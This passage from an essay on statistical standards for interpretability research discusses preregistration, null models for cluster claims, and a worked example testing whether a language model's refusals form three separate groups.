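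Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and to number the assumptions behind it in the main text. Authors would also test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it. This would catch papers that treat a steering effect as proof that the model's units are the ones in the dictionary. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these lists of assumptions could become boilerplate.

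Neither proposal does much to prevent undisclosed searching. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes that researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, disclose their pilot work, and list in advance every variation they will report. The paper covers behavioural experiments on AI agents, but the problem is the same. In 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

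Vaccaro seems right that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result without reporting the search. This is a reply to some economists who consider preregistration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Interpretability adds another difficulty because anyone can compute a public model's activations before registering a plan. The safest protection is for someone else to write the test prompts after registration.

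Mahale proposes a criterion for explanations that companies file with regulators. The analyst lists the defensible analyses in advance, uses fixed code to convert each result into a claim, and checks whether the most common claim comes from a large enough share of the analyses, such as 80%. In Mahale's circuit study, the share was 41%. The criterion detects results that depend on the analyst's choices, but agreement between analyses doesn't show that the structure is real. K-means with k = 3 always returns three groups, so if every analysis used it, the claim "three groups" would score 100% even on data with no groups.

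*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for minimal guidelines that the research community can keep revising, and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

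None of the null models in *The Dead Salmons* is designed to represent data without clusters, so a test could reject several of them even when a network's activations form one stretched cloud.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These groups are useful | Better results than one group gives, on held-out data | Whether the boundaries are real |
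| These groups are separate | More separation than a covariance-matched Gaussian shows, or a gap that no single-peaked distribution explains | How many groups there are |
| There are exactly k groups | A mixture-order test that rejects k − 1 but not k, and the same answer as the sample grows | Whether the components are separate |
| The model uses them | Interventions that change the output as predicted, and more than random changes of the same size do | Whether the groups are discrete |

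A paper needs evidence only for the claims it makes. Evidence that a cluster is separate does not show that the model uses it, and a model can also use a quantity that varies continuously. The Gaussian comparison is the weaker of the two options for showing separateness. It supports only the claim that the data do not follow a single Gaussian distribution, so a paper that uses the word "separate" should preferably show a gap.

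Even the first claim requires more data than researchers often use. In the steering example discussed earlier, one vector succeeded on 95 of 104 prompts and the best clustered version succeeded on 99. Even if the researchers had fixed the number of clusters in advance, the most favorable case is that four prompts improved and none got worse, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Comparing the clusters with an arbitrary division into the same number of groups would also show whether these particular boundaries matter.

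Some researchers think usefulness is the only standard that matters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubt that models contain a set of "true concepts" to discover. They argue that an approximate account might be enough for goals such as debugging a model or detecting deception. So they tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of recognising harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data.

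A linear probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The latents did help the researchers notice irrelevant formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts.

The objection is reasonable for many purposes, and the first row of the table allows for it. If true units don't exist, the other tests should mostly fail, and a researcher can still publish the groups as useful. But Smith and colleagues' own result shows that usefulness is not an easy standard to meet. Claims of usefulness also need controls. *The Dead Salmons* points out that a benchmark without a null model or an estimate of uncertainty can give a spurious explanation a good score.

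Strict null models can also hide real structure. Abrahao's covariance-matched Gaussian, for example, reproduces part of the effect of real clusters, so a researcher who fails to reject it should report finding no evidence of clusters but should not treat the result as evidence that there are none. A dip test is a useful second check because its null model does not match the data's covariance.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With millions of tokens, almost any departure from the null model is significant, so researchers need effect sizes. Abrahao reports shares of variance, which are comparable across models, but well-separated groups can account for a tiny share. For a gap, a better measure is how far the density falls between the two peaks. These are the values for two equally large Gaussians with the same spread:

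| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Density at the midpoint, compared with the peaks |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3% lower |
| 3 | 36% lower |
| 4 | 73% lower |

With enough data, a dip test would reject the hypothesis of a single peak in all three cases, but few readers would call the first pair separate. Researchers should state in advance how deep a gap must be to count as separation, so that readers can see this judgement.

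### A worked example: three kinds of refusal

Suppose a paper studies a language model with 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional activations. It claims that at layer 14 the model has three sub-concepts of refusal, which correspond to refusing because it lacks the knowledge, because the request is harmful, or because it lacks the ability. So far, the evidence is that k-means with k = 3 returned groups that fit these descriptions.

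In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and format. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, one is harmful, and two are controls that the model should answer. Subtracting the controls gave a direction for each kind of refusal. In six models, the two directions had a cosine of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe for what the two kinds share scored about 0.45 above a shuffled-label baseline, while a probe for what distinguishes them scored only 0.11 above it. The two kinds of refusal therefore differ but share a lot, and a difference in direction does not establish a gap between them.

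The researcher in the example also combines topics with templates to write prompts. The topic "dentists" and the template "What is the phone number of…" can produce a request about a dentist in a town that does not exist, a dentist the user wants to frighten, or a dentist who is calling the user at that moment. Every template appears with all three reasons, so wording alone should not produce the groups. Some requests combine two reasons to fill any gap that the choice of prompts would otherwise create.

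The researcher also has to keep the unclear cases. Son and colleagues had 384 pairs of refusal prompts after a first round of quality checks. They then dropped sets whose controls failed further checks or that any of the six models handled differently than intended, which left 213 sets. This filtering suits a comparison of two clear kinds of refusal, but in a test for separate groups it could remove the points that would fill the gap between them.

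The final data set has 6,000 refused requests, each on a different topic. It includes one activation per request, taken from the last token before the reply. A topic plays the role of a document. Half the topics and half the templates go into an exploration set, with about 1,000 requests for each reason, and the rest go into a test set.

On the exploration set, the researcher tries all 26 layers, k from 2 to 8 and five seeds, which makes 910 clusterings. This is fine as long as the paper reports it. The researcher then registers layer 14, k = 3, the directions to examine, the tests and the smallest effects that will count.

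The test set needs no correction for the other layers, because the researcher uses only layer 14 there. Without a test set, the researcher would have to repeat the whole search on simulated data that keep the correlations between layers. One way is to build each simulated request from the n real ones:

x̃(ℓ) = x̄(ℓ) + Σᵢ zᵢ(xᵢ(ℓ) − x̄(ℓ)) / √(n − 1)

Here xᵢ(ℓ) is the activation of request i at layer ℓ, x̄(ℓ) is the average activation at that layer, and the weights zᵢ are independent standard normal draws. Using the same weights at every layer gives Gaussian data with the right covariance within and between layers. If the paper also claims that the groups appear *only* at layer 14, the researcher has to test all 26 layers, each at a threshold of about 0.002, and show that the tests had enough power to find groups at the other layers.

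Tests for clusters often lack power in high dimensions. But three centres always lie in a plane, so the researcher can find that plane in the exploration set and test for gaps in two dimensions. The plane will be slightly wrong, which makes the groups look closer together. If the groups have a standard deviation of 1 in all d dimensions, their centres are Δ apart, and the exploration set has n correctly grouped requests in each, the distance that remains along the estimated line between two centres is about

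Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/n)

For centres three standard deviations apart, this gives a separation of 2.4 with 1,000 requests per group but 1.6 with 200. The peaks merge below 2, so a real gap would not show up in the smaller exploration set. A report of a negative result should include this calculation or a similar simulation.

The researcher first compares the test set with Gaussian data that has the same covariance in the plane. If the three groups are round, equally large and four standard deviations apart, their within-group sum of squares is about 27% of the total, compared with 46% for the Gaussian. Mixtures of reasons that fill a triangle continuously could also give a lower percentage than the Gaussian, so the researcher then looks for gaps, starting with a dip test along the line from the most distant group to the other two. The researcher then cuts off that group at a boundary fixed in the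 exploration set and tests the remaining points along the line between the other two centres. This straight cut does not create a second peak in a bell-shaped cloud. Both tests must be significant, and both gaps must be at least 25% deep.

To support a claim of three groups, a bootstrap test should reject two components and not reject three. The test uses ten directions from the exploration set because a fourth group might lie outside the plane. The researcher repeats it on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 requests. If the estimated number of groups rises from three to four to six, it depends on the amount of data.

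Even a stable count of three would describe only these prompts, which the researcher wrote with three reasons in mind. A claim about the model needs refusals that nobody selected to fit those reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 11 prompt sets from four benchmarks, including incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. The directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6. Most of these directions were computed by subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts, so they may partly reflect the prompts' topics. Still, it would not be surprising to find more than three kinds of refusal.

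To test whether the model uses the groups, the researcher moves activations from one centre to another and records the reason the model gives for refusing. The refusal rate alone would reveal little, because when Joad and colleagues steered three models strongly along each of the 11 directions, most combinations of model and direction led to refusals of nearly all prompts, harmful or not. The directions differed most clearly in how they made the models refuse. Some made the models cite safety or illegality, and others made them express confusion or point out that they aren't human.

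Suppose that moving harmful requests to the "ability" centre raises the share of replies that cite a lack of ability from 5% to 45%, while random moves of the same length raise it to 7%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and control behaviours. If the move changes two control behaviours by 5 points each, the score is 40/(40 + 5 + 5), or 0.8. An effect of 0.4 points with two side effects of 0.05 points each would have the same score, so a paper should report the raw effects too.

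Each outcome permits a different wording:

| Outcome | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| No test passed | "We divided refusals into three groups for convenience." |
| Held-out benefit only | "Dividing refusals into three groups improves this task." |
| Beats the Gaussian, but no gaps | "Refusals do not form a single Gaussian cloud. We found no evidence of separate groups." |
| One gap | "Refusals of these prompts form at least two separate groups." |
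| Both gaps, but the count keeps rising | "Refusals of these prompts form at least three separate groups." |
| Both gaps and a stable count | "Refusals of these prompts form three separate groups, and we found no evidence of a fourth." |
| Both gaps, a stable count and a successful intervention | The previous wording, plus "Moving an activation between groups changes the reason the model gives." |
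| Successful intervention, but no gaps | "Refusals vary in ways that affect the reason the model gives. We found no evidence of discrete kinds." |

The last row is closest to what Joad and colleagues found, except that they did not test for gaps. Their results support the claim that several directions affect how a model refuses, but not yet the claim that there are a number of separate kinds of refusal.
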